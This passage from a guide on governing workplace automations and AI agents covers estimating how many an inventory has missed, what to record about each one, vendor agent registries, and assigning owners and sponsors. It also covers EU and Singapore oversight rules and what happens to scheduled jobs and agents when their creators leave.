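| The sales analyst's renewal agent | Model bills; people who see the quotes | The agent filter in the sign-in logs |
| The recruiter's agent | The recruiter | Everywhere else |

Checking model bills would find only one of the five. Checking scheduled jobs would find the two that AI-specific tools are unlikely to look for.

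### Estimating what the search has missed

Two overlapping lists of automations make it possible to estimate how many are missing from both, though no search can prove that it found everything. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

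For automations, the two catches are two sources. Suppose that billing records contain 400 automations, sign-in logs contain 300, and 240 are in both. Billing therefore includes 240 of the 300 automations in the logs, or 80%. If it includes about 80% of all automations as well, the total is 400 / 0.8 = 500. In general:

estimated total = (number in first source × number in second source) / number in both

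The estimated total here is 400 × 300 / 240 = 500. Together the two sources contain 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different automations, which leaves about 40 that neither has. Even when the method's assumptions hold, chance affects the estimate. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 18 either way, so the number missing from both could be roughly 20 to 60.

The method assumes that appearing in one source makes an automation neither more nor less likely to appear in the other. This is rarely quite true in an organisation, and the most common failure makes the estimate too low. If the company also has 100 agents like the recruiter's, which can't appear in either source, the three counts and the estimate of 500 stay the same, but the true total is 600. A milder version of this problem occurs when careful developers give their agents both a separate billing key and a proper login, while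 careless colleagues do neither. The lists then overlap heavily, and the search looks more thorough than it was.

The estimate can also be too high. An organisation might have 300 AI agents and 200 ordinary scripts. Its billing records contain 240 of the agents and none of the scripts. Its sign-in logs contain 180 scripts but only 120 agents, because many agents sign in as people, and 96 agents are in both sources. The formula gives 240 × 300 / 96 = 750, which is 50% more than the real total of 500. The fix is to apply the formula to one type of automation at a time. For agents alone, it gives 240 × 120 / 96 = 300, which is correct.

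Poor matching inflates the estimate as well. An agent might be "key-7731" on the bill and "svc-quotes" in the logs. If staff miss 24 of the 240 matches, the overlap falls to 216 and the estimate rises to about 556. Consistent names help, and Microsoft advises customers to begin each agent's name with its department or function. Both sources should also cover the same period, or an agent deleted in between will look like an omission from one of them.

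A third, very different source is the best check for a blind spot that the first two share. Suppose interviews in a few departments turn up 50 automations, and only 30 are among the 460 already known. If those departments are reasonably typical, the first search found about 60% of what exists, and the total is closer to 460 / 0.6, or 767, than to 500. These calculations can't identify the missing automations, but they can help a manager decide whether another month of searching is worth the money.

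### What to record about each one

An inventory entry needs enough detail for a stranger to decide whether the automation should continue, and to stop it safely if not. Nine fields cover this. Here they are for the renewal agent, as someone might fill them in after finding it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Sends renewal quotes to customers whose contracts are about to end |
| Trigger | Schedule, Mondays at 07:00 |
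| Credentials | The sales analyst's own login |
| Systems touched | Reads the customer database; sends email in the analyst's name |
| Owner | None since the analyst moved to purchasing |
| Sponsor | None |
| Last useful result | Quotes of 14 September, two of which customers accepted |
| What depends on it | The renewals team, which no longer writes quotes by hand |
| Who can stop it | The analyst, or an administrator of the platform it runs on |

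The owner and the sponsor are often different people. Microsoft describes owners as an agent's technical administrators, and sponsors as accountable for its purpose and lifecycle decisions. Working out who should fill these roles is a separate job, and until someone has done it, "none" is a more useful entry than a guess.

People are most likely to get the "last useful result" field wrong, because it is tempting to copy in the date of the last run, which shows only that the software started. An agent may run every Monday for a year and send quotes to an address that nobody reads, so someone has to find a person who used the output and ask when they last did. For credentials, the entry should name the account or key and say where it is stored and when it expires, but it should never include the password or key itself, because anyone who stole the inventory could then use it.

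It is harder to find out what depends on an automation than what the automation depends on. The renewal agent's permissions show that it reads the customer database, but not that another team has stopped doing the work by hand. Whoever fills in this field has to follow the output to the people or programs that receive it. The "Who can stop it" field should name someone who currently has the necessary rights, which are worth checking. Owners and sponsors of agents with Microsoft's special identities can disable those agents from their own account pages, and administrators can do so centrally.

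### The agent registries of 2026

The large cloud companies now sell agent catalogues that fill in part of the inventory automatically. Microsoft released Agent 365 in May 2026 at $15 per user per month. Microsoft says organisations had registered more than 50 million agents there by November, but that count doesn't show how many still run or have an owner.

Microsoft automatically adds agents that staff build with its own tools, such as Copilot Studio, to its list. For agents elsewhere, an administrator has to connect each platform and supply credentials. In mid-2026 Microsoft supported four outside platforms, from Amazon, Google, Salesforce and Databricks, and an administrator had to press a button to update the list. By November the company was extending support to OpenAI, Anthropic, SAP, ServiceNow and others. The entry for each connected agent includes its owner, where it came from and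 the tools it uses.

These connections need their own entries in the inventory. To set up the Amazon connection, the administrator had to create a key for an account that could list, run and delete agents. If a company did this in June and the administrator later left, it would have a powerful forgotten credential. Microsoft has since announced a preview of connections that need no stored key.

Agent 365 also displays a count of agents without owners and a count of "unmanaged" agents, meaning those that people create or manage outside it. Its usage measures rely on agents reporting their activity to Agent 365, so an agent that doesn't report could appear unused. Microsoft offers the usage filters only to smaller organisations, but its page gives the limit as 4,000 agents in one place and 4,000 users in another.

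In May 2026, Microsoft could detect only one kind of agent running on employees' computers, OpenClaw, and only on Windows machines that the employer managed through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. Microsoft has since announced wider coverage of local agents.

People don't register agents they have forgotten, so the "complete view of all agents in your organization" that Microsoft advertises may be incomplete, since it relies partly on "any agents you register yourself". *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026) reports that Microsoft has hundreds of thousands of internal agents, and that its IT department still checks the automatic inventory for accuracy and settles discrepancies with the product teams. A manager on the project had expected the technology to be the hardest part, but it was harder to get IT, security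 and business teams to look at the same information every week and decide on it together.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, takes a similar approach with its Agent Registry, which became generally available at the end of August after a preview in the spring (AWS, 2026). InfoQ (2026) reported that the registry can list agents wherever they run, including on other companies' clouds and on a customer's own premises. But according to AWS, automatic detection covers only agents and gateways on AgentCore, its platform for running agents, and a customer needs a separate registry for each geographical region. An agent running on an ordinary rented server doesn't appear unless someone adds it.

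The automatic entries also give no owner or purpose. Each one contains only a technical address, a type and a link to the original, under a name made up of account and resource numbers. AWS presents the product mainly as a way for developers to find and reuse each other's agents, and a developer who wants to call an agent needs its address more than its history. That may also be why AWS removes the entry when somebody deletes the agent. An organisation that may have to explain an agent's decisions two years later should keep its own copy of the entry.

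Google's registry automatically finds agents in only one project, the unit into which Google Cloud divides a customer's resources. Google Cloud's *Register agents* tells customers to add agents from other projects by hand. Even within that one project, according to Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents*, only agents on the company's dedicated agent platform register without extra steps. On Cloud Run, a general service for running programs, an agent is registered automatically only if the developer marks it as an agent when deploying it.

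All three registries cover only AI agents and the tools they use, so they would not include the hospital's nightly job. They are the quickest source available within their own platforms, but they work best for agents whose builders followed the rules, and they are likely to miss an abandoned trial in another project or region. A company can measure this gap with the same arithmetic as before. If 200 agents appear in the model bills and the registry contains 120 of them, it is probably missing about 40% of the agents that run often enough to cost money. Idle agents need a different comparison, perhaps with the list of keys that the company has issued.

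## Naming a person who answers for each one

The inventory entry for the renewal agent has "none" under both owner and sponsor. After a first search, an organisation will have many entries like it, and others that name someone who has left. To fix these entries, the organisation has to decide what powers each named person gets and whether one person is enough. It also has to get someone to accept responsibility for each automation, which it can't do by searching company records.

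### Owners and sponsors

Microsoft has published an unusually explicit division of the work for Entra Agent ID, its product for agent identities. An owner handles an agent's settings and credentials, while a sponsor decides whether it still needs its access and should continue. Microsoft expects owners to be developers or IT staff, and sponsors to be team leads, product managers or others who understand the agent's purpose. During a security incident, the sponsor may have to judge whether the agent was behaving as intended, which someone who knows only the settings often can't do. An optional manager can request access for the agent but can't change or delete it.

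| | Owner | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Required when someone creates the agent | No | Yes, at least one |
| Who can hold the role | Individuals and software accounts, but not groups | Individuals and some kinds of group |
| Change settings and credentials | Yes | No |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Re-enable it | Yes | No |
| Delete it in a way that others can undo | Yes | Yes |
| Restore it, or delete it for good | Yes | No |
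| Change who the sponsors are | Yes | Yes |

Until September 2026, Microsoft's guidance listed sponsors as able to enable agents as well as disable them. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), from Entra Diff, a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows the new wording. Under that wording, a sponsor who disables an agent by mistake has to ask an owner or an administrator to re-enable it. It is unclear whether Microsoft changed the software or only corrected the description.

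The rule makes sense for most agents. Wrongly stopping one usually does less harm than wrongly letting it run, and someone technical has a reason to check it before restarting it. But the rule could also make a sponsor hesitate to stop an agent. If the renewal agent's sponsor has doubts on a Sunday evening, disabling it may mean that no quotes go out on Monday, and the sponsor can't restart it alone. Because owners are optional, there may be no owner to ask, in which case only an administrator can do it. Sponsors should find out in advance who that administrator is.

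The requirement to have a sponsor can be met without anyone choosing one. If a person creates an agent and names nobody, Microsoft's system makes that person the sponsor. If the analyst had built the renewal agent this way, she would have been its sponsor from the first day. Microsoft doesn't apply this default to staff with agent-administrator roles, because they would end up responsible for every agent they set up. Microsoft says sponsors of published agents typically come from the teams that use them. A good time to replace the creator as sponsor is therefore when colleagues begin to depend on the agent.

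Microsoft lets a software account own an agent so that a managing service can change or delete it. An agent could therefore have an owner on record but no human who knows how it works.

These roles exist only for agents with Microsoft's special identities, which the renewal agent lacks, but an inventory can list an owner and a sponsor for any automation. For the hospital's nightly copy, the owner might be a technician and the sponsor the head of the department that reads the reports. The marketing manager can be both owner and sponsor of her web-form link, at least while she stays in the job. Having two people is safer when an automation writes to customers or moves money, because someone who enjoys maintaining it is unlikely to ask whether it should exist.

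### One person or a team

An automation with only one named person will eventually lose that person. Suppose 15% of staff leave or change jobs each year. If nobody updates the inventory, about 39% of its names will be wrong after three years (1 − 0.85³). With two names for each automation, only about 15% of automations would have no valid name left, provided the two people leave independently of each other. But their departures are often linked, because a reorganisation can move a whole team at once.

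A team outlasts its members, but each member can assume that someone else is handling a problem, which psychologists call the bystander effect. Evidence on how it works among software staff comes from code review, in which a second programmer checks a change before it goes live. At Meta, the programmer who wrote the change could ask either a particular colleague or a whole team for a review.

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that randomly split about 12,500 Meta programmers into two equal groups. When programmers in one group sent a change only to a team, the software also picked one reviewer at random from its top three suggestions. It did not do this for the other group. Adding a named reviewer cut the time that changes spent in review by 11.6%, and reviewers spent about as long as before on each change. Changes that already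 had an individual reviewer showed no significant slowdown, although one developer had worried that the added reviews would push others aside.

A study at Mozilla, *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. It analysed about 66,000 changes to the Firefox browser. Waiting times were almost the same whether the review request went to a group or an individual. Changes sent to groups were less likely to break something that had previously worked, with an odds ratio of 0.70. For example, if a change had a 25% chance of causing such a fault after an individual request, the chance after a group request would be about 19%.

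The Mozilla requests weren't assigned at random, so the difference may come from the kinds of team that use groups. The researchers suggest that people who volunteer for a review may suit it better than people the programmer picks. Some Mozilla teams use the group to find one reviewer, and delete the group request once a member takes it on so that others don't spend time on it.

The two results are compatible, because Meta added a name to a team that everybody could still see, while Mozilla compared groups with individuals. Both suggest keeping the team and making one member responsible. Neither study covers ownership of automations, where the bystander effect is probably stronger. A colleague waiting for a code review will complain if none comes, but nobody is waiting for a decision about an agent that seems to work.

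An on-call rotation, in which team members take turns responding to problems, combines the two, because the team's name stays in the record and one person is on duty at any moment. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook (now Meta) managed responsibility for its software, and identifies individuals and on-call rotations as the two most important kinds of owner. A rotation suits the owner's job, which is mostly repairs, better than the sponsor's, because a person on duty for one week has little reason to ask whether an agent should exist next year.

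Microsoft lets an agent have up to 100 sponsors, including at most five groups, and every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that only certain kinds of group are accepted so that administrators can find out quickly and reliably who is responsible for an agent. But a group of 80 people does little to show who is responsible. Microsoft is also trying out policies that set a minimum number of sponsors, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. A minimum helps when a sponsor leaves, but it doesn't stop sponsors from each assuming that another will act.

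One permitted kind of sponsor is a dynamic group, whose membership depends on facts such as a person's department. If the renewal agent's sponsor had been a dynamic group for the renewals staff, the analyst would have dropped out when she moved to purchasing and her successor would have joined. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* warns that such a change can take up to 24 hours, but that delay hardly matters here. As a sponsor, the successor would have had the power to disable the agent but still wouldn't have known it existed, so the agent would have been orphaned despite having a correct, current sponsor on record.

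### Why the recorded owner goes out of date

According to Ahlgren and colleagues, Facebook already had standard processes, such as escalation, to prevent anything from being without an owner. They were concerned with whether the recorded owner was still the most suitable one, which they call "ownership health". Their work covered a few hundred types of software asset, including many millions of files.

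Facebook's data warehouse had about 100,000 data pipelines, which are scheduled jobs that move or process data. Over four months, staff changed the pipelines' recorded owners about 10,000 times, or roughly 80 times a day.

The normal rate was probably lower. Deliberate cleanups of the records pushed the count to several hundred on several days, so multiplying the total by three would overstate the yearly figure. The 10,000 may also count some pipelines more than once. But it includes only changes that somebody made, so it misses any pipeline whose engineer moved to another team without anyone editing the record. The figure can't show how many of the 100,000 records were wrong at any one time, but it does show that a large company had to keep correcting them.

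An owner tag (a label attached to a piece of software, giving a person's name) goes out of date because of changes outside the software. The analyst's move to purchasing didn't change the renewal agent, so anyone who saw her name on its tag afterwards would have had no reason to doubt it.

Guessing the owner from past activity doesn't solve the problem. Before the experiment, Meta's tool for suggesting reviewers relied partly on who had written the lines under review, and Rigby and colleagues found that it kept suggesting people who had moved to other projects.

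Facebook built a system called Ownesty that recalculates who owns each asset. It starts with the owners already on record and the logs of people's work, such as a database tool's record of who carried out each administrative task. For each asset, simple rules cut the thousands of possible owners to a shortlist of between 3 and 100, which a machine-learning model then ranks. Ownesty's designers trained separate models for different types of asset, using earlier cases in which an employee had accepted or rejected a suggested owner.

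Ownesty shows a reason with each suggestion, which an employee then accepts or rejects. Accepting it changes the record, and either answer becomes training data for the next model. The designers preferred small decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions, because people can follow how they reach a result.

Ahlgren and colleagues give several reasons for wanting people to decide, at least where the system is less confident. The best candidate may have just left the company, or several people may be equally suitable, and then the logs contain no right answer. They also call choosing an owner a social process, in which people reject, delegate or escalate a suggestion, and not only on factual grounds. They contrast this with image recognition, where people generally agree whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. Two managers, however, may each have good reasons to say that a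 pipeline belongs to the other.

The paper gives no accuracy figures for Ownesty, so readers can't tell how often employees accepted its first suggestion. Its training method also has a weakness, because if employees accept suggestions without much thought, the next model is trained on any errors they miss.

### Working out the owner from records

Gilat and colleagues published the first detailed measurements of this approach for cloud resources in November 2026. They studied the organization that didn't use its owner tags. Their system first learns the organization's habits, such as whether a label on a server usually matches the name of a code repository. It tests each link on real data and keeps the ones that work. Then an AI agent investigates each resource with the help of several other agents, searching work tickets, code history, activity logs and staff directories. For example, if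 a resource's name contains "payments" and "api", the agent looks for tickets and code about the payments service.

In this system, neither software accounts nor people who have left can be owners. If an automated process created a server, the agent traces the server to the code change or ticket behind it, and then to the people who wrote or reviewed that change or ticket.

The researchers sort the ties between a person and a resource into five kinds and give each kind a weight. They lower the weights when the resource has an explicit owner, because there is then less need to find anyone else.

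| Tie to the resource | What it means | Usual weight | Weight if there is an explicit owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit owner | The person's name is on the resource, or a log shows that the person created it | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Direct work | Builds, changes, runs or answers for it | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Indirect work | Does the same for something around it, such as the account it sits in | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Relies on it | Uses it or builds on it | 0.25 | 0 |
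| Peripheral | A weak link, such as a mention | 0.1 | 0 |

If nobody does direct work on a resource, indirect work counts as 1.0 instead of 0.5. The main measure, weighted recall, is the share of the total weight that a system finds. A server with two direct workers and one indirect worker has a total weight of 2.5, so a system that finds one direct worker and the indirect one scores 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%.

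The test covered 100 resources of 50 different types, all rented from Amazon by one organisation. For comparison, the researchers ran Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, with read-only access to the organisation's systems and no preparation. They combined the candidate owners from both systems and had a language model check each piece of evidence against the records. The specialised system reached a weighted recall of 92.1%, compared with 54.8% for the general agent, and found at least one confirmed owner for 99 of the resources, compared with 89.

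When a resource had a named owner, the two systems did about equally well, finding 47 and 48 of the 49 explicit owners. When it had no explicit owner, the specialised system found 117 of the 123 people who did direct work, while the general agent found 47. Code history supported 46% of the specialised system's confirmed owners but only 2% of the general agent's. The general agent found more of the people with weaker ties, 29 of 40 against the specialised system's 20.

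Few of the proposed names were wrong. The checks rejected 12 candidates from the specialised system and 10 from the general agent. Eight of the rejected candidates in each group had left the organisation or were missing from its directories. The specialised system scored 86.6% on weighted precision, which penalises wrong names and weak ties, and the general agent scored 77.4%.

Investigating each resource cost $0.63 with the specialised system and $0.68 with the general agent, at list prices and excluding the initial learning stage. At the specialised system's rate, investigating 500 automations would cost about $315.

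Besides the researchers' interest as employees of a security vendor, the study has several limitations. They tested one organisation and don't know whether the learning stage would work as well in another. They chose the weights themselves. The general agent received no definition of ownership, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap. The judge was the same language model that both systems ran on. It agreed with the researchers on 23 borderline cases they had labelled by hand, but they didn't compare its verdicts with those of independent people.

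Recall is also measured against only the people that the two systems found between them. The capture-recapture formula gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Of the 141 direct workers in the combined pool, the specialised system found 131 and the general agent 53, so both found 43. The estimated total is 131 × 53 / 43, or about 161. That leaves about 20 whom neither found, and it lowers the specialised system's share of direct workers from 93% to about 81%. The true share may be lower still, because the two systems use the same model and read many of the same records.

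This method would probably work less well for automations that staff build themselves. Tickets supported 65% of the specialised system's confirmed owners, and code history supported nearly half. A sales analyst who builds an agent in an afternoon on a no-code platform may leave neither. The activity log went back only 90 days, so it would not have helped with an automation set up two years ago. The method looks more promising for something like the hospital's nightly job, where an IT department kept records as it worked.

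### Getting someone to accept

If the records did contain enough about the renewal agent, a system like this would identify the analyst. She is the agent's explicit owner, because she created it and it uses her login, and she still works for the company. Her successor in renewals only relies on the agent, and the researchers' weights give that tie a value of zero once the analyst has been found. Yet the successor or the successor's manager should decide whether the agent continues.

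This isn't a mistake in the study, which was meant to find whom to contact when a security tool finds a fault. The analyst is an excellent person to contact, because she can explain what the agent does and how she set it up. But while a computer can look up who has worked on something, only the person concerned can commit to taking responsibility for it from now on. In their evaluation, Gilat and colleagues checked their candidates against records and didn't ask the people themselves.

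Recording the top-ranked name as the responsible person would be worse than leaving the entry as "none", even though it would fill the inventory overnight. People would stop looking for the right person, and the person named might not know they were responsible. Microsoft recognises this risk in its own product. When a sponsor leaves, the role passes automatically to that person's manager, and Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that nobody gets a message unless the organisation has set one up.

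A computed list is better used as a list of people to ask. The analyst can say what the agent does and who needs it now, and might name the head of renewals, whose team depends on the quotes. The question to that person should describe the agent in ordinary words, because few people could give a meaningful answer to "Are you the sponsor of svc-quotes?" For example, it could read: "This program emails renewal quotes to customers every Monday. Will you decide from now on whether it continues, and deal with complaints about it?"

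The person must be able to refuse, and a refusal is useful. If the head of renewals doesn't want the agent, there may be no reason to keep it. If she wants it but thinks sales should answer for it, someone senior to both departments has to decide. Facebook's employees could likewise reject a suggestion, delegate it, or take it to a superior.

An inventory should record, next to each name, the date that person accepted responsibility for the automation. A manager can then tell which people agreed to the role and which names were only guesses. If an organisation has 500 automations, with names for 430 and acceptances for 210, the 290 without an acceptance need attention, including the 220 that already have a name.

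Asking takes far more effort than searching. At five minutes per automation, 500 conversations take about 42 hours, while the computer's part costs about $315. Sending one email with sixty automations and a single "accept" button would save time, but a busy manager will press it and be hardly better informed than a sponsor who was never asked. It is worth starting with automations that write to outsiders, move money or hold wide access, and listing the rest as having no sponsor for a while.

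Giving the work to whoever has the most free time doesn't help much either. In another of the Meta experiments, with about 28,000 programmers, the software moved less busy colleagues up its list of suggested reviewers. Programmers often passed over those who didn't know the code, and they chose the top suggestion for only 20% of changes, down from 30%. They could choose someone better from lower on the list, but an inventory with one name per automation offers no alternative, so an unsuitable sponsor may stay there for years.

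A signature is weak evidence that somebody can do the job. If an automation can safely miss a run, a new sponsor could disable it on a quiet day and then have it switched on again. This would show whether the sponsor can find the switch and knows who the owner is, and whether anyone notices the gap. The renewal agent could be tested this way on a Tuesday, although that would not show whether anyone notices the gap.

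### What the rules ask for

In the European Union, organisations that use high-risk AI systems in their work will have a legal duty to assign people to oversee them. High-risk uses include many decisions about hiring and credit. Article 26 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires these organisations, called deployers, to assign human oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. The EU amended the Act in summer 2026 and postponed this duty until December 2027 at the earliest. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the wording of the duty did not change.

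"Natural persons" means human beings, so a department or a shared mailbox would not be enough. The sentence also sets conditions that a name in a database can't meet by itself. Microsoft's sponsor has the authority to stop an agent but may lack the technical competence to oversee it. An owner probably has that competence, but Microsoft doesn't require an agent to have an owner. If a company has let sponsorship pass to a manager without telling him, it could give a regulator his name but would struggle to show that he had any training.

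The lending agent that turned down an applicant would very likely fall under Article 26. So might the recruiter's agent, which picks out job candidates. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity, but the recruiter uses her agent for work, even though she pays for it herself. It is hard to say whether she or her employer is the deployer. In practice, an employer can't assign anyone to oversee an agent it hasn't found.

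Singapore has taken a broader and softer approach. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. IMDA later asked for feedback and case studies and issued an updated version, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

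IMDA says agents need special attention because organisations usually assign responsibility by the fixed steps in a process, and agents don't follow fixed steps. Several parties, including outside suppliers, may also be involved with the same agent, so each can believe that another is in charge. In its framework, IMDA therefore asks organisations to define who does what. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams among the groups that should have set responsibilities.

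Singapore's framework is less strict than the European rule about naming an individual. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes its advice to tie each agent to a supervisor, either a human user or a department, that authorises the agent's actions. An organisation could follow that advice and still have an agent that nobody watches because everyone in the department assumes a colleague is doing it.

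Most automations in an ordinary inventory fall outside both sets of rules. The renewal agent doesn't make decisions that the AI Act treats as high-risk, and the hospital's nightly copy is a script with no AI in it. Someone will have to answer for these only if the organisation's own policy requires it.

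## When the owner leaves or changes jobs

Even a sponsor who has properly accepted responsibility for an automation will one day resign or change jobs. Whether the automation keeps running after that depends mostly on whose credentials it uses. An automation that signs in as its creator tends to stop when the employer closes the creator's account, while one that uses a service account or a stored key keeps running.

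Both outcomes can do harm. Suppose the sales analyst had resigned instead of moving to purchasing. Her login would have closed on her last day, and the renewal agent would have failed the following Monday. The renewals team no longer writes quotes by hand, so customers with expiring contracts would have received no quotes until somebody noticed the missing income. If the agent had used a service account, the quotes would have gone out as before, with nobody checking them.

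### What happens on each platform

A job in a server's own scheduler usually runs under an account on that machine, not an employee's company login. The hospital's nightly copy probably works this way, which would explain why it kept running after its technician retired.

GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs for software developers, ties each schedule to an "actor", the user in whose name it runs. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, whether a schedule runs depends on whether the actor's account is active, not on whether the actor still belongs to the organisation that holds the code. Some employers create and control their developers' GitHub accounts, and closing an account stops the schedules that run in its name. Other developers use their own accounts, which an employer can block from its code but can't close. These developers can resign and lose all access to the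 company's projects but remain the actors behind its nightly jobs.

The actor may also be someone who doesn't know the job exists, because anyone who changes a project's default branch (the main version of its code) becomes the actor for its schedules. Notifications still go to whoever last edited the timing. After such a change, a job can depend on one person's account while its failure messages go to a colleague who left last year.

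GitHub seems to have changed this rule, or at least its description of it. In 2024 a GitHub user, edwardcookemacu, who had one or two thousand code repositories to set up, asked in *Scheduled actions in an enterprise* how organisations manage schedules at scale. The user understood from the documentation that a schedule stopped when the last person to set it left the organisation. A company that based its leaving procedure on that rule and never revised it would now leave jobs running.

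CircleCI, a rival service, works more like the older rule. Its help article *Scheduled Pipeline Stopped Running After a Team Member Left* explains that every schedule runs as a specific user and stops without warning when that user leaves. This is apparently the most common reason a working schedule stops when nobody has changed its settings. A change of role can have the same effect if it removes a permission the job needs. CircleCI suggests running schedules under a service account. The job then keeps running when people leave, but their departure no longer draws attention to it.

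In Power Automate, a flow contains stored logins to the services it uses, and it can fail when those logins belong to someone who has left. An administrator can add a co-owner to an orphaned flow, which lets that person change it, but someone still has to replace the old logins. According to Microsoft's *Change owner of a solution flow*, changing the main owner works only for flows that belong to a "solution", a package of related components. For any other flow, the new owner has to import an exported copy.

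Microsoft planned to make orphaned flows easier to find by listing them in its administration console. azurecurve's *New Functionality In Microsoft Power Automate 2024 Wave 2* (2024) describes a list that shows each flow's last owner and the number of days since its last run, and lets an administrator reassign the flow or turn it off. An administrator can't tell from these details what a flow is for, so one who works quickly down the list will be guessing whether to reassign it or turn it off.

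Each new agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, gets its own identity. Simform, a consultancy that builds agents for other companies, reports that this has been mandatory since July 2026 and that the system creates the identity as soon as someone starts building. Closing the builder's account doesn't close the agent's identity, but the agent may lose any tools that use the builder's login while keeping the rest. Some older agents still don't have their own identities, because Microsoft only began moving them automatically in September 2026, according to Entra Diff.

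| Automation | Runs as | When the person leaves the company | When the person only changes teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's scheduled job | An account on the server | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| GitHub Actions, employer-controlled accounts | The actor | Stops once the employer closes the account | Keeps running |
| GitHub Actions, developers' own accounts | The actor | Keeps running | Keeps running |
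| CircleCI | A named user | Stops without warning | Stops if the person loses a permission it needs |
| Power Automate | The logins stored in the flow | Can fail | Keeps running while the logins still have access |
| Copilot Studio agent with its own identity | The agent's identity | Keeps running, perhaps without some tools | Keeps running |

An administrator can test a product that isn't in the table by scheduling a harmless job, such as a daily email, from a spare account, then disabling the account and checking whether the email still arrives. The test is worth repeating after deleting the account, because deletion can have a different effect.

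The last column is more worrying. Almost everything keeps working when an owner changes teams, so a company that waits for something to break will rarely find out that a handover was due.

### Who inherits a Microsoft agent

Microsoft has changed its handling of departed creators several times in little over a year. In August 2025 it announced a "Missing an Owner" filter, which lets administrators find Copilot agents whose creators have left. Administrators could delete or block these agents, but only those made with one of two Microsoft tools. Microsoft did not plan to let them assign a new owner until October (*Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls*, 2025), so for the first few weeks they could only shut down a useful agent or leave it without an owner.

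The next step was to act when the person leaves, before anyone has to search. Microsoft's identity system has "lifecycle workflows", lists of tasks it runs when somebody joins, changes roles or leaves. Microsoft first offered two trial tasks for agents, one to email the departing sponsor's manager and one to email any co-sponsors. It later added a third, which transfers the sponsorship to the manager.

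Two Microsoft templates now combine these tasks. By default, the template for leavers runs on the leaving date in the person's record. The template for role changes runs when a detail such as the person's department or group membership changes. Both require an Agent 365 licence.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether a company needs to set any of this up. Its overview of agent governance states that a departing sponsor's role is "automatically transferred to their manager", and *Manage agent identities in your organization* makes the same claim. The workshop guide that warns of silent transfers goes further, saying that the transfer happens even without a workflow.

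The instructions for administrators describe a narrower process. In Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks*, the transfer is an optional task that looks up the sponsor's manager, adds the manager as a sponsor of each agent, and removes the original sponsor. It works only if the sponsor's record names a manager, and Microsoft describes no alternative if that field is blank. Microsoft also says an administrator has to choose the task when creating a workflow. Simform concluded from the same documentation that sponsorship moves only through a workflow of this kind.

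Other evidence supports Simform. Microsoft describes the automatic transfer as a feature of the two new templates. In an online question session in May 2026, it told customers that ownership requirements, reviews and expiry were "handled manually" for the time being (Microsoft, 2026). Semperis, a security vendor, points out that an agent can end up with no sponsor after a company deletes the sponsor's account. If the role always passed to a manager, that should happen only when the sponsor had no manager on record.

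"Automatically" probably means that a workflow transfers the sponsorship once somebody has set it up. The workshop guide conflicts with this reading, so there may be a built-in fallback for some cases. But Microsoft gives a trigger, timing and exceptions only for the workflow. A company should assume that sponsorships won't transfer until it has a workflow running, and should check by making a spare account the sponsor of a test agent and putting that account through the leaving process.

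### Sponsors who exist only on paper

Companies usually disable a departing employee's account first and delete it later. Until it is deleted, the account stays in the directory, so an agent sponsored by that employee still appears to have a sponsor, according to Semperis. Microsoft's overview page therefore leaves the agent out of its count of unmanaged agents, which includes only those with neither an owner nor a sponsor. Semperis sells a product that finds these cases, but anyone can check its reasoning against Microsoft's own templates. The standard template for an employee's last day disables the account, and a separate one deletes it later.

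If a company keeps disabled accounts for a year, for instance to preserve old emails, an agent could still list a former employee as its sponsor for a year after they leave.

Power Automate has the same weakness. Microsoft's example script for finding orphaned flows checks whether at least one owner or co-owner exists in the directory, but not whether that account is enabled. A flow whose only owner has left the company still passes until the account is deleted.

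A group can sponsor an agent, so if the last member leaves, the agent's sponsor on record may be an empty group. Microsoft also lets guest accounts, which companies often give to contractors, act as sponsors, but a contractor's record may have no leaving date to trigger a workflow.

An easier approach is to list the agents and flows that name an account when the company disables it. This takes a few minutes per leaver and doesn't depend on how Microsoft counts. Microsoft's search query for agents with disabled owners does something similar in bulk, if someone remembers to run it.

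### What the manager inherits

Passing everything to the manager makes some sense, because the manager still works there, knows roughly what the team does, and has the standing to ask questions. A poorly informed sponsor is better than none, because they can at least disable the agent.

The transfer task moves every agent the person sponsored, with no setting to select particular agents or a different recipient. Microsoft's sample email tells the manager that a colleague has moved and that "you have taken over their agent ID sponsorships", but it doesn't name the agents or explain what they do. Companies can edit the message and should add those details.

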